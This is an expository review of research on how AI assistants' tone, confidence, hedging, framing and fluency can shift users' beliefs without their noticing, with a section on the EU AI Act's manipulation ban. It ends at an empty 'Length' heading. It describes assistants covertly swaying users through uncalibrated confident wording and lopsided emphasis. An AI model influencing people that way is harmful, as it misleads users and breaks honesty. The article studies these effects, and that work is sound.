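# Detecting Persuasion by AI Assistants That Works Through Tone, Confidence, Framing and Fluency

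## Two routes to persuasion and what it means not to notice

People ask AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude about medicines, mortgages and elections, and the answers sometimes change what they believe. Some of that change comes from the facts and reasons in an answer. Some may come from how the answer is written, such as whether it sounds confident, reads easily, flatters the person who asked, or puts one consideration well before another. A feature like this is a *peripheral cue* when it can change a belief without the reader weighing the argument.

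Whether the user notices the influence is separate from which route it takes. *Covert influence* is a change in belief that the assistant causes and that the user does not notice or does not trace to its cause. A user can notice a cue and still be swayed by it, and a careful reader can be misled by an argument that looks sound without ever suspecting it. Psychology has a well-developed theory of how cues and arguments persuade, but it offers less on what people notice while they are being persuaded.

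### The two models

Richard Petty and John Cacioppo's *elaboration likelihood model* is based on the fact that nobody can think hard about every message. "Elaboration" means thinking about a message's content by testing a claim against what one knows, coming up with objections, or working out where a reason leads. How much people elaborate depends on their motivation, such as whether the issue affects them, and their ability, such as whether they are distracted or know enough. People who think a lot take the *central route*, where their attitudes follow the merits of the arguments, while those who think little take the *peripheral route*, where their attitudes follow cues such as the speaker's expertise or good looks. The model describes a continuum, so most real cases fall between the two routes. In these cases both arguments and cues affect attitudes, and cues matter less as people think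 more.

The route should also matter after the conversation ends, because on this model a belief someone reached by thinking lasts longer, guides behaviour more and resists counter-arguments better than one that came from a cue.

Shelly Chaiken's *heuristic-systematic model* makes a similar distinction. In systematic processing, people examine all the information they can use. In heuristic processing, they apply a rule of thumb, such as "experts are usually right". The models differ mainly in how the two kinds of processing combine. *Persuasion by a Single Route* (Kruglanski and Thompson, 1999) summarises both models fairly before criticising them, and lists three possibilities in Chaiken's account. Careful thinking can turn up evidence that overrides the rule of thumb. The rule can also bias the thinking, so that an expert's arguments seem better than the same arguments from someone else.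 Finally, the effects of the two can add up. The second possibility is a problem for anyone testing an assistant, because a user could read every line carefully and still judge each one more favourably because of its confident tone.

Chaiken (1980) tested the model by varying the number of arguments in a message and how likable the communicator was. Participants with a high stake in the issue changed their opinions more after six arguments than after two, and likability made no difference to them. Participants with a low stake changed more for the likable communicator, and the number of arguments made no difference.

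### The 1981 experiment

Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981), in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, saw a weakness in that design. People can see that a message has many arguments without thinking about any of them, so the number of arguments might itself be a cue. An assistant's bulleted list of nine reasons raises the same problem. Petty and colleagues therefore kept the number of arguments at eight and varied their quality.

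Their participants, 145 undergraduates at the University of Missouri, believed that they were rating recordings for broadcast quality. Over headphones each of them heard the same man argue that final-year students should have to pass a comprehensive exam in their main subject before they could graduate. The researchers varied three things independently, which made eight groups:

- Involvement. Half of the students read that the policy changes would come the next year, so that the exam could fall on them. The rest read that the changes would come in ten years.
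- Source. Half learned that the speech drew on a report by a class at a local high school, and half that it drew on a report by the Carnegie Commission on Higher Education, with a Princeton professor in the chair.
- Arguments. The strong version offered statistics and data, for instance that the exam had reversed a decline in test scores at other universities. The weak version leaned on opinion and anecdote: a friend of the author's had taken such an exam and now had a prestigious academic job.

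Afterwards the students gave their view of the exam. The table shows each group's average in standard scores, where 0 is roughly the overall average and 1 is one standard deviation more in favour.

| When the exam would come | Arguments | Expert source | Non-expert source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next year | Strong | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Next year | Weak | −0.38 | −0.58 |
| In ten years | Strong | 0.40 | −0.12 |
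| In ten years | Weak | 0.25 | −0.64 |

The results fit the pattern the model predicts. Among students who might face the exam, strong arguments beat weak ones by about 1.1 on average, and the expert source beat the high-school class by only about 0.1. Among students the exam would not affect, the advantage of strong arguments shrank to about 0.3 and the advantage of the expert grew to about 0.7.

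The experiment became a classic on fairly modest evidence. Each group had about 18 students, and the interaction between involvement and expertise only just reached statistical significance (F = 3.92, p < .05). Petty and colleagues later added a comparison group of 18 students who heard no message and scored −0.18. Of the eight original groups, only the two that heard strong arguments for an exam they might have to take differed reliably from it. Uninvolved students who heard the expert did not score reliably higher than students who heard no message, so part of the "expert effect" may be the high-school class putting people off, a possibility that Petty and colleagues raise themselves.

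Argument quality also affected how expert the author seemed, and it did so more than the Princeton label. On an 11-point scale, students rated the expert author's qualifications at 6.8 and the non-expert's at 5.7. Students who heard strong arguments rated the author at 7.6, compared with 4.9 for weak arguments, regardless of the author's stated expertise. Cue and argument are even harder to separate in an assistant's answer, where the same sentences contain both, so studies need to vary argument quality and the cue independently.

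The 1981 experiment also differs from the case of an AI assistant because its cue was a label on the source, while tone, confidence and ease of reading are features of the text. Whether these features influence readers the way a label does is an empirical question.

### One feature, several jobs

Petty and Briñol write in *Psychological Processes Underlying Persuasion* that, under the elaboration likelihood model, any feature of the source, message, recipient or context can affect attitudes through one of several processes, and how much the person is thinking determines which. Influence through a confident tone, a warm tone or smooth prose therefore can't be classified as peripheral from the cue alone.

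Suppose a user asks an assistant whether a mole needs a doctor's attention, and the assistant says flatly that it does. A user who is half reading can take the confident tone as a cue that the answer is probably right. A user who is thinking hard can reasonably give the tone some weight as evidence if this assistant usually hedges when the facts are unclear. But the tone can also bias that user's thinking, leading them to look for confirmation and overlook a gap in the answer. If a user hasn't decided whether the answer is worth their time, the tone can determine how closely they read it.

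Experiments support at least some of this. Kruglanski and Thompson describe a 1983 study by Puckett, Petty, Cacioppo and Fisher in which people paid closer attention to arguments from a socially attractive source, so the attractive source increased agreement when the arguments were strong and reduced it when they were weak. Petty, Cacioppo and Heesacker studied rhetorical questions in 1981, which are a feature of style and therefore closer to an assistant's prose than a professor's title is. They found that rhetorical questions made uninvolved people think more about the message but disrupted the thinking of involved people.

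Reversals like these make averages hard to interpret. If confident wording helps good arguments and hurts bad ones, a study that pools both can find no effect of confidence because the two effects cancel out. The multiple roles also make it hard to judge quickly whether a tone is ethical. A tone that matches how likely a claim is to be true helps the reader, but using it for a shaky claim misleads them through the same mechanism.

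### The objection that there is only one route

Kruglanski and Thompson think the two routes are one. In their *unimodel*, all persuasion consists of drawing conclusions from evidence by if-then reasoning, and cues and arguments are two kinds of evidence. In their example, Dr Smith, an environmental specialist, says that freon in household appliances destroys the ozone layer and that the law should therefore prohibit it. One listener accepts the conclusion because they believe that anything that thins the ozone layer should be illegal. Another accepts it because they believe that what experts say is true and that Smith is an expert. Researchers would put the first listener on the central route and the second on the peripheral route, although both reasoned from a rule and a fact to a conclusion.

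On this view, the 1981 result comes from length and order. The description of the source was short and came before the eight long arguments. People who make little effort take in whatever is brief and early, and only people who make more effort get much out of the rest. Kruglanski and Thompson found the same confound in all 13 prominent studies they reviewed from both camps. The cue came before the arguments in nine studies and alongside them in four, and it looked easier to process in all 13.

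So they made the cue longer, using a one-page résumé of a "Mr David Whittaker", who had worked either on university curricula or on physical education for primary-school children. Students read the résumé and then a letter in which he argued for the comprehensive exam. Half of the students, all at the University of Maryland, had read that their own university might adopt the exam the next year, and the other half that some schools in the Midwest might. On a scale from −4 to 4, students who thought that their own university might adopt the exam averaged 0.22 after the expert's résumé and −0.95 after the non-expert's. Among students who had read about the Midwest, the source's expertise made no reliable difference. Expertise therefore mattered more to the involved students, the opposite of the 1981 result. In a second experiment, all of the students were involved, and half had to remember a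 nine-digit number while they read. The expert had a clear advantage among students who had no number to remember (0.71 against −0.74), but not among those who did. A third experiment added a two-sentence résumé, and distraction reliably changed the effect of expertise only when the résumé was long.

Defenders of two routes can answer that a page of relevant qualifications serves as evidence when someone with a stake in the matter studies it closely. The multiple-roles principle already allows for this. Kruglanski and Thompson quote Petty and Cacioppo as saying that peripheral persuasion can involve fairly complex inferences, as long as the person does not scrutinise the arguments. If so, the résumé experiments refute the equation of source information with the peripheral route, which the model never needed. Kruglanski and Thompson maintained their position in *The illusory second mode, or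 the cue is the message* (1999), a reply to 15 sets of commentators, including Petty and Chaiken. *Dual routes or a one-way to persuasion?* (2022), a conceptual comparison of the two models, sides outright with the elaboration likelihood model and rejects its supposed flaws.

The defence works, but it makes the model harder to test. If the same résumé is a cue when people think little and evidence when they think a lot, the model can explain almost any result after the fact, unless researchers separately measure how much people think.

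Someone testing an assistant does not have to choose between the two-route account and the unimodel, because both predict that information that is easy to take in has an advantage when people make little effort. Confident wording adds almost nothing to read and arrives with the arguments, so under either theory we would expect it to have the most influence on a user in a hurry. The unimodel's lasting contribution is its warning that a comparison between a short cue and long arguments is partly a comparison of lengths.

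### The replication dispute

In 2016 Many Labs 3, a project in which many laboratories ran the same set of studies, repeated a 1983 experiment by Cacioppo, Petty and Morris. The original experiment had found that argument quality matters more to people with a high *need for cognition*, meaning people who enjoy thinking. If argument quality does not matter more to people who think more, the main sign of the central route is missing.

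The replication had 2,365 participants. According to FORRT's *Effects of need for cognition on message evaluation, recall, and persuasion*, an entry in an atlas of replications, strong arguments were more persuasive than weak ones, and argument quality accounted for about 3% of the variation. But the interaction between argument quality and need for cognition was not reliably different from zero.

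Petty and Cacioppo replied that the replication had departed from good practice in ways that could explain the failure. Luttrell, Petty and Xu (2017) tested some of those criticisms and found that their revised protocol produced the original pattern, while the Many Labs 3 protocol did not. In *Observe, Hypothesize, Test, Repeat*, Ebersole, Alaei and colleagues (2017) repeated the comparison at nine sites with 1,219 people. They found the interaction with the revised protocol, but it was much smaller than Luttrell, Petty and Xu had estimated (f² = 0.025, a small effect by the usual conventions). They could not confirm that the revised protocol does better than the old one (p = .135), but they still recommend using it, with large samples.

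The effect probably exists but is small, and nobody has shown why Many Labs 3 missed it. The wider literature is more favorable to the model. Simply Psychology's *Elaboration Likelihood Model* cites a 2015 meta-analysis of 134 effects by Carpenter that broadly supports it. It also describes a 1983 advertising experiment in which the endorser's fame swayed people with no stake in the product, while the quality of the claims swayed those who expected to choose one soon. Still, an effect of the size that Ebersole and colleagues found would be very hard to detect in a study with 18 people per group. A small study that finds no interaction between an assistant's tone and the user's involvement is therefore very weak evidence that none exists, and a small study that finds a large one has probably overestimated it.

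### Peripheral and covert are different questions

Persuasion by either route can be covert or not, because covertness depends on what the person knows about how the message worked on them. In the 1981 experiment, the cue was in plain view. The students read who had prepared the report, and they rated the expert's qualifications higher.

| | The user notices the change and knows what caused it | The user misses the change or credits the wrong cause |
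|---|---|---|
| Peripheral route | A tired user asks which of two phone contracts to take. The answer is breezy and certain. The user thinks "it sounds sure, that will do" and signs up. | A user asks whether a supplement prevents colds. The answer is polished and assured, and it convinces them more than a plainer version with the same claims would have. They put it down to the evidence. |
| Central route | A user asks for the best case against buying a flat this year, weighs the reasons, changes their mind and can name the reason that did it. | A user compares a heat pump with a gas boiler. Every point in the answer is true, but running costs fill three paragraphs and installation costs half a line. The user reasons carefully from what stands out and never sees the tilt. |

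The heat pump case is an example of *emphasis framing*, making some true considerations prominent and leaving others in the background. People easily overlook such cases because they usually picture hidden persuasion working on a lazy reader. The heat pump user is not lazy, so advice to slow down and think might not help them at all, though it would help the person with the supplement.

The phone contract example, by contrast, involves a cue but no deception about it. People often have good reason to save effort, and a user who knowingly relies on tone has made a choice, though perhaps a poor one.

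### Four ways of not noticing

"Users did not notice" can mean at least four things, and a study that establishes one of them has not established the others.

A user may not notice the cue. For example, someone can finish an answer without realizing that it contained no "probably" or "might", even though they would have seen this if they had looked.

A user may not notice the intent to persuade. The Missouri students heard a persuasive speech but thought their job was to judge the sound quality. It is odd to ask about an assistant's intent, because the aim may belong to the company that wrote its instructions, to an advertiser, or to nobody, if the tone is a by-product of training. A user who reports that the assistant "wasn't trying to persuade me" may be right and still have changed their mind.

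A user may leave a conversation leaning towards one side and believe they always leaned that way. Only a record of their earlier belief can show that it changed. Petty and colleagues measured attitudes once, after the speech, so their data cannot show whether any individual student's attitude changed, let alone whether the student noticed.

Finally, a user may know that they changed their mind but not know why. The person with the supplement would sincerely say that the evidence persuaded them. People's reports of what caused their beliefs are weak evidence by themselves.

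A user who never noticed the cue that changed a belief cannot have traced the change to it. But a user can also notice the flattery, suspect a sales motive, know that their belief has changed, and still attribute the change to the facts. This influence is covert even though the user could describe the cue in detail. An awareness check, a question or task that tests whether a participant noticed the influence, will miss it if it covers only the tone.

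### What European law prohibits

The European Union's AI Act contains a definition of manipulation that covers part of this ground. Article 5(1)(a), in the wording that the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices* reproduces, bans the sale, deployment or use of an AI system under these conditions:

1. The system deploys "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness" or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques".
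2. The objective or the effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. This causes them to take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
4. The decision causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to them or to someone else.

Another law firm, Arthur Cox, stresses in *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* that all of the conditions have to hold. The Act's explanatory text on harm, on the European Commission's *Recital 29* page, refers to sufficiently important adverse effects on physical or psychological health or financial interests.

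The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. Two days later the Commission published guidelines interpreting the prohibitions. According to the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), it had approved them as a draft that would apply only after formal adoption, once all the translations were ready. The German regulator Bundesnetzagentur's page *Prohibited practices* dates the full set of translations to 29 July 2025 and describes the guidelines as non-binding. The guidelines still allow ordinary persuasion. Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* reports that they describe personalised advertising, for example, as "not inherently manipulative". The Commission and national authorities began enforcing the Act on 2 August 2026, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency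 requirements* (2026). Manipulation and deception are still listed first among the nine banned practices on the European Commission's *AI Act* page. The ninth, which concerns sexual imagery, took effect in December 2026.

The article's ban on subliminal techniques matches the strict sense of not noticing a cue. Recital 29 describes sounds, images and video that people cannot perceive, whereas anyone can perceive a confident sentence. A case about an assistant's tone would therefore have to rest on the ban on manipulative or deceptive techniques, where the wording does not require that the person be unaware. The article does contain the word "purposefully", which fits badly with a tone that nobody chose. However, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* interprets the ban as applying even without an intention to manipulate, and the article accepts either a distorting objective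 or a distorting effect.

Most cases that don't qualify fail the harm condition. A user who becomes somewhat more confident in a cold remedy has made no decision and suffered no harm, even if the influence was covert. A user who stops taking prescribed heart medication after a smooth and mistaken answer might meet the third and fourth conditions, but a regulator would still have to show that the system used a manipulative technique and that the technique impaired the decision. An experiment that finds a covert belief shift provides at most one part of the evidence the regulator would need.

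## Confident and hedged wording

People who know a subject usually sound surer about it than people who are guessing, so listeners have some reason to believe a confident speaker more. But a language model can write "certainly" as easily as "possibly", however strong or weak its grounds for the answer. Anyone testing an assistant's tone therefore needs to know how much confident wording sways people and how much it should.

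### The confidence heuristic

In *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, Price and Stone (2004) asked college students to evaluate two fictional financial advisers who estimated the chances that various stocks would rise. One adviser was reasonably well *calibrated*, meaning the stated chances roughly matched how often the adviser was right, and the other was overconfident. According to Wake Forest University's *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001), a press release about the experiments, both advisers called the same number of stocks correctly, yet two thirds of the students would rather have hired the overconfident one. The students also thought this adviser knew more. Price and Stone use the term *confidence heuristic* for the assumption behind these judgements, that a more confident adviser knows more and is right more often.

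The name "confidence heuristic" suggests a shortcut for people who are not thinking hard, but the evidence on that is mixed. One of Price and Stone's experiments suggested that students with a higher need for cognition liked the overconfident adviser more. *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* (Palmeira and Heath, 2025) found that reflective thinkers see moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones, unless the situation leaves little doubt. Enjoying thinking and being reflective are different traits, so both results could hold, and neither suggests that careful readers ignore tone.

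Vullioud, Clément and colleagues, in *Confidence as an expression of commitment*, give another reason to believe a confident speaker. Someone who claims to be certain loses more reputation if the claim is false, and listeners can take that risk as a sign of good faith. This reason applies poorly to an assistant. A user who catches a confident mistake may trust the assistant less, but its other users never hear about the mistake.

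### When a confident mistake costs credibility

Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007), in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*, tested how people judge a confident speaker who gets something wrong. In their first experiment, which Jarrett (2007) describes in *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error*, 48 students read a courtroom transcript in which a witness was either absolutely sure or admitted to being uncertain. Students found the sure witness more credible, except when the witness got a time wrong by an hour and a half, in which case they found the uncertain witness more credible. In the second experiment, 103 people compared a confident and an uncertain witness to a car accident. They found the confident one more credible until they learned that both had been wrong about something else that day, and then their preference reversed. MacCoun,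 Spellman and Tenney conclude from later experiments that people treat confidence as a valid sign of accuracy until they get evidence about how well the two match.

Users of an assistant often don't get that evidence. To study what difference this makes, Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, had people guess strangers' weights from photographs. Participants made an estimate, saw an adviser's estimate and confidence level, and could then revise their own. The confident advisers' confidence levels averaged 95%, and the unsure advisers' averaged 30%. Some advisers were always right and others always wrong, regardless of how confident they were.

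In the first study, 184 participants learned the true weight after each of the first five photographs. They gave the lowest credibility ratings to confident advisers who had been wrong, and confidence had no reliable effect on how far they moved their estimates towards the adviser's. The second study, with 377 participants, varied whether people could find out how accurate the adviser was. The table shows how far they moved from their own first estimate towards the adviser's, where 0 is no movement and 1 is full adoption.

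| Feedback on the adviser's accuracy | Confident adviser | Unsure adviser | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.72 | 0.63 | .20 |
| At the price of one lottery ticket | 0.77 | 0.54 | .011 |
| None | 0.93 | 0.60 | .003 |

When participants had to give up a ticket for feedback, a confident adviser also made them less likely to check. Only 35% of people with a confident adviser ever bought feedback, compared with 53% of those with an unsure one. People who never bought it moved twice as far towards a confident adviser as towards an unsure one (0.83 against 0.42), while confidence made no difference to those who did. Participants chose whether to buy, so this difference between buyers and non-buyers could reflect the kind of person who checks. But the drop in checking is a randomised result, and it means that a confident tone can keep users from discovering that the confidence is unreliable.

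People don't always lose standing when their overconfidence is exposed. *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?* (Tenney, Meikle and colleagues, 2019) reports experiments in which participants learned how badly overconfident people had performed. Participants then thought less of those who had put their confidence into words than of cautious people. Those who had shown it through their manner, such as voice and posture, stayed ahead of cautious people, unless the manner clearly went with a claim that could be proved false. An unhedged sentence from an AI assistant may work like a confident manner, because it sounds sure without stating a level of confidence that anyone could check later, but these experiments didn't test that.

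### Three levels of confidence in AI answers

Sah and colleagues compared very confident advisers with very unsure ones, so they couldn't tell whether moderate confidence persuades more than either. Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, added a middle level of confidence and found that it had the largest effect.

The 304 American participants each judged 24 claims. Half were factual claims to mark as true or false, and half were opinions from a Reddit debating forum. For each claim, participants set a slider between 0% and 100%, with the midpoint blocked so that they had to take a side. They then read an AI-generated answer, set the slider again, and rated from 0 to 100 how much the answer had influenced them.

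The answers came in two levels of detail and three of confidence, and every participant saw all six combinations. A language model first wrote a short answer with one source and one key fact, then a fuller version with at least two sources, two facts and two statistics. Both used the model's default plain wording, without hedges or emphatic words, which Wu and colleagues call medium confidence. The model then rewrote each answer twice, once with hedges such as "I'm not sure" and "It is not clear", and once with assertions such as "Undoubtedly" and "I am confident".

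The researchers measured how many points participants' beliefs moved towards the assistant's side (belief shift) and whether participants changed sides (belief switch). The table gives averages, along with regression coefficients relative to hedged answers and their standard errors.

| | Hedged | Plain | Assertive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average belief shift | 10.6 | 15.6 | 13.2 |
| Coefficient for shift | reference | 5.84 (1.16) | 3.42 (1.16) |
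| Coefficient for switch, in log-odds | reference | 0.76 (0.18) | not significant |
| Average self-rated influence | 56.7 | 63.1 | 61.9 |
| Coefficient for self-rated influence | reference | 3.50 (1.11) | 6.02 (1.11) |

Confident wording roughly doubled the odds that a participant would change sides, compared with hedged wording. High detail had effects of similar size, with coefficients of 3.72 for belief shift and 0.87 for switching sides. Detail and confidence did not interact reliably, so detailed, confident answers moved beliefs most because the two effects added up. The kind of claim mattered at least as much as either, with beliefs shifting 6.57 points less on opinions than on facts.

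There is fairly strong evidence that hedging makes an answer less persuasive, but much weaker evidence that assertive wording persuades less than plain wording, because Wu and colleagues compare each with hedged answers and report no direct test between the two. Their shifts differ by about 2.4 points. In a balanced design, the standard error of that difference should be close to 1.2, so the difference would be borderline significant.

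The rewriting also changed more than tone. Another hedge, "I cannot provide a definitive answer", changes what the answer claims, so a reader whose opinion shifts less after seeing it is responding to content. The hedged and assertive answers also contained extra phrases that the plain ones lacked. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) describes a better-controlled method for the same three tones. It swaps single words such as "might", "likely" and "definitely", assigns the tone independently of whether the text contains an error, and checks that the edits don't change the length.

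Participants moved away from the assistant's position in 19.3% of trials. The rate was 22.7% for hedged answers and 17.6% for plain ones. Wu and colleagues report 45.1% for assertive answers, which must be a mistake, since their case counts give about 17.5%.

#### Did participants notice?

On average, people rated the assistant's influence lowest after hedged answers, which were also the answers that moved them least. So they had some sense of when an answer had affected them. But they were rating the influence of the whole answer, so a high rating doesn't show that anyone noticed the effect of the wording. Wu and colleagues don't report how closely individual ratings followed individual shifts, so the study can't show whether the influence was covert.

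Plain answers had the highest average ratings for perceived influence, but assertive answers had the larger coefficient. One possible reason for this discrepancy is that, in a regression with an interaction term, these coefficients describe only the low-detail answers.

#### Limits of the experiment

The assistant was always right on the factual claims, so the experiment shows how tone affects the acceptance of correct answers but doesn't show whether an assertive tone helps a false one. Unlike users in an ordinary conversation, participants could see their first rating on the slider while they made the second, so they knew exactly how far they were moving.

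Wu and colleagues also removed ten people who scored below 50% on the fact-checking task. Because the assistant was always right, people scored low by disagreeing with it, so this rule may have excluded some of the people the assistant persuaded least. Participants read fixed answers and couldn't ask follow-up questions, and nobody measured whether the shifts lasted.

### Reliance on overconfident models

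Whether an assistant's confidence misleads people also depends on how often it is wrong when it sounds sure. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) measured this for three models from 2024, GPT-4o and two sizes of Llama 3.1. The models answered about 7,500 multiple-choice exam questions in five languages, with examples that prompted them to include a phrase such as "I think" or "I am 100% sure". The share of strongly worded answers that were wrong, which the paper calls the *overconfidence rate*, averaged 15% for GPT-4o, 39% for the larger Llama model and 49% for the smaller one.

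The reliance experiment included 45 bilingual speakers for each of three language pairs (English with French, German or Japanese). Participants saw a hard geography question and only the opening of a model's reply, such as "I think it's...", and chose between relying on the model and looking the answer up. Because they saw no answer to evaluate, this isolates the effect of the wording. Multiplying the reliance rate by the overconfidence rate estimates how often a person would rely on a strongly worded answer that is wrong.

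| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relied on strong wording | 66% | 55% | 62% | 79% |
| GPT-4o's strongly worded answers that were wrong | 11% | 16% | 15% | 15% |
| Estimated reliance on wrong answers | 7.5% | 8.7% | 9.6% | 11.7% |

The estimate combines errors on exam questions with reliance on geography trivia, so it assumes that people would treat the two alike. The differences between languages are still informative. GPT-4o hedged far more in Japanese, where 59% of its confidence phrases were weak. That may not protect Japanese speakers, since the same bilingual people relied more on hedged answers in Japanese than in English. Presumably hedging is more routine in Japanese and so is a weaker sign of doubt. A test of an assistant's tone in English can't simply replace a test in another language.

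Rathi and colleagues also report that people rely on plain answers even more than on strongly worded ones, which agrees with the pattern in Wu and colleagues' averages. This matters because models rarely express a level of confidence unless prompted. An audit that counts words like "definitely" would miss the wording that people seem to trust most.

### From first-person hedges to accurate ones

An obvious remedy is for the assistant to say when it is unsure. According to *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026), Kim and colleagues found in 2024 that "I'm not sure, but..." made people rely less on a model's wrong answers, and that the impersonal "there is an uncertainty, but..." was less effective. Later work has focused more on whether assistants hedge in the right places than on which phrase works best.

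In September 2026, *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* reported a test of two ways of placing hedges in a model's replies. When the researchers used the right answers to hedge exactly the turns where the model was wrong, people's acceptance of those turns fell from 59% to 34%, while acceptance of correct turns barely changed. When the hedges instead followed the model's own uncertainty, they appeared on 29 wrong turns and 13 correct ones, and no difference was statistically significant. Acceptance still fell by about 16 percentage points on the wrong turns that the model flagged and by about 18 on the correct ones, so the hedges seem to have made people warier without helping them tell right from wrong.

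Models have had trouble hedging in the right places. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (Tao, Yeh and colleagues, 2025) measures the chance that a randomly chosen right answer from a model is worded more confidently than a randomly chosen wrong one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. GPT-5-mini scored 0.76 on one set of factual questions but only 0.54 and 0.57 on two others. Telling it to hedge when uncertain raised the scores to 0.81, 0.60 and 0.67. Fine-tuning a smaller model on suitable examples also helped. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) describes a way to rewrite a finished answer so that its hedges convey a chosen level of confidence without changing its meaning.

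Displays of uncertainty can backfire as well. Villavicencio and colleagues gave 192 people medical questions with AI answers, half of them wrong, and varied only how the screen showed the model's uncertainty. Colouring individual words by uncertainty made people agree with the AI more often. Scores for each step of the reasoning made them less likely to search the web or open the links provided. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy. The study tested graphics rather than phrases, but it shows that a signal meant to prompt caution can lead people to check less.

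### How far a confident tone should move a reader

A confident tone is legitimate evidence when the assistant is right more often in the cases where it sounds sure. Bayes' rule shows how much evidence it provides. Suppose a user thinks there is a 30% chance that grapefruit juice interferes with their medicine, and the assistant replies that it certainly does. The rule is:

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × likelihood ratio

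Odds are the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false, so a user who thinks a claim is 30% likely starts with odds of 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. After a confident "yes" from the assistant, the user should multiply those odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable that answer is if the claim is true than if it is false. This calculation assumes that the assistant is equally accurate whether the true answer is yes or no, and that the user's own reasons are independent of the assistant's. If the assistant's answers are 95% accurate when it says "certainly", the ratio is 0.95/0.05 = 19, the odds rise to about 8.1, and the user should be 89% sure. If they are 70% accurate, the ratio is 0.7/0.3 = 2.33, the odds rise to 1, and the user should be 50% sure.

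A user who takes "certainly" to mean 95% confidence when only 70% is justified can end up 39 points too confident, though the size of the error depends on how confident the user was to begin with.

| Belief beforehand | Warranted belief at 95% accuracy | Warranted belief at 70% accuracy | Excess if the user assumes 95% and the truth is 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68% | 21% | 47 points |
| 30% | 89% | 50% | 39 points |
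| 50% | 95% | 70% | 25 points |
| 90% | 99% | 95% | 4 points |

Wording is a concern when it changes people's belief in a claim more than is warranted. People who had good reason to doubt the claim are the most exposed to this effect.

These figures cover the whole effect of a confident answer, including the effect a plain "yes" would have had. If the assistant's plain answers are right 80% of the time, a plain "yes" should raise the user's belief from 30% to 63%. If the assistant is right 95% of the time when it says "certainly", the user should end up 26 points higher than after the plain answer. If it is right only 70% of the time, the user should end up 13 points lower. An experiment that compares the two wordings measures only this difference, so a tester can't call a tone effect excessive without knowing how accurate the assistant is with each wording.

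Rathi and colleagues' data suggest that about 89% of GPT-4o's strongly worded English answers were right, compared with 81% of its English answers overall. A reader with no view of their own therefore had reason to be about eight percentage points more confident in a strongly worded answer than in an average one. For the larger Llama model the figures were 64% and 67%, so strong wording gave no reason for extra confidence. Both models date from 2024, and a tester would have to measure the accuracy of each kind of wording again for the assistant and type of question being tested.

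Hedged wording can also mislead people. In Wu and colleagues' fact-checking task, hedged answers were as accurate as the rest, yet across the whole experiment hedging made people change their views less. Participants couldn't know that the hedges were uninformative, so they reasonably took "I'm not sure" at face value. On the factual claims, the hedges gave them a reason to doubt correct answers.

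## Fluency, length, warmth and flattery

If smooth prose, a long explanation, a friendly manner or praise for the user changes a reader's belief, it does so by making the answer feel truer, better supported or more welcome. None of these cues states how likely the answer is to be right, whereas readers can take "certainly" as such a statement. Researchers know much more about some of the four cues than others. Psychologists have studied ease of processing since the 1970s, but hardly at all in AI text, whereas several large experiments since 2025 have tested flattery by AI assistants.

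### Fluency

*Processing fluency* is how easy a text feels to read and understand. The usual explanation for its effect on belief is that people meet true claims more often than any particular false one, and familiar claims are easier to process. Ease is therefore some evidence of truth. But clear print and well-built sentences also make reading easier, and a reader who mistakes that ease for familiarity will believe the claim a little more without any better evidence for it. This influence would usually be covert, since readers who knew where the ease came from could discount it.

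*Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth* (Reber and Schwarz, 1999) tested whether people are more likely to believe statements that are easier to read. Participants judged statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read against a white background. They called the hard-to-read statements true at about chance level, and the easy ones reliably more often. Because the claims were the same in both colour conditions, the test isolated the effect of legibility. However, Hansen, Dechêne and Wänke found in *Discrepant fluency increases subjective truth* (2008) that easy print made statements seem truer when they followed statements that were harder to read. An assistant that always writes smoothly may offer little of this contrast.

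Repetition has a better-established effect. In 1977 Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino had students rate the truth of 60 plausible statements in each of three sessions, two weeks apart. Average ratings of the 20 statements repeated in every session rose from 4.2 to 4.6, then 4.7, on a seven-point scale. A 2010 meta-analysis of 51 studies by Dechêne, Stahl and colleagues put this illusory truth effect at about half a standard deviation when people compare repeated statements with new ones, and about 0.4 when repeated statements are compared with their own first ratings. An assistant that gives its conclusion in the opening line, in a bullet point and again in a summary also repeats a claim, although the experiments usually leave a gap between repetitions. Repetition also does more than make a sentence easier to read. People may remember having seen the claim and assume that it came from somewhere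 else, so the illusory truth effect doesn't show that smooth prose persuades.

Other fluency effects have replicated poorly. Lev-Ari and Keysar reported in 2010 that people found trivia less believable when someone with a foreign accent read it aloud, but Souza and Markman found no such effect in 2013. Another experiment suggested that a hard-to-read font makes people think more carefully and solve more trick questions. Meyer, Frederick and colleagues (2015) pooled that experiment with 16 attempts to repeat it and found no effect on the number of correct answers. Making an assistant's text harder to read is therefore unlikely to make its users more careful.

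Nobody seems to have varied how easily an AI answer reads while keeping its claims the same. Ju, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models*, tested a strategy they call the "Fluency Effect", but only on language models. Each model tried to persuade a listener, played by the same model, of a false claim, and it could change its arguments as well as its style. Studies of coloured print and repeated trivia make it plausible that fluency has some effect on human readers of AI prose, but the size of that effect is unknown and can't be estimated from those studies.

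### Length

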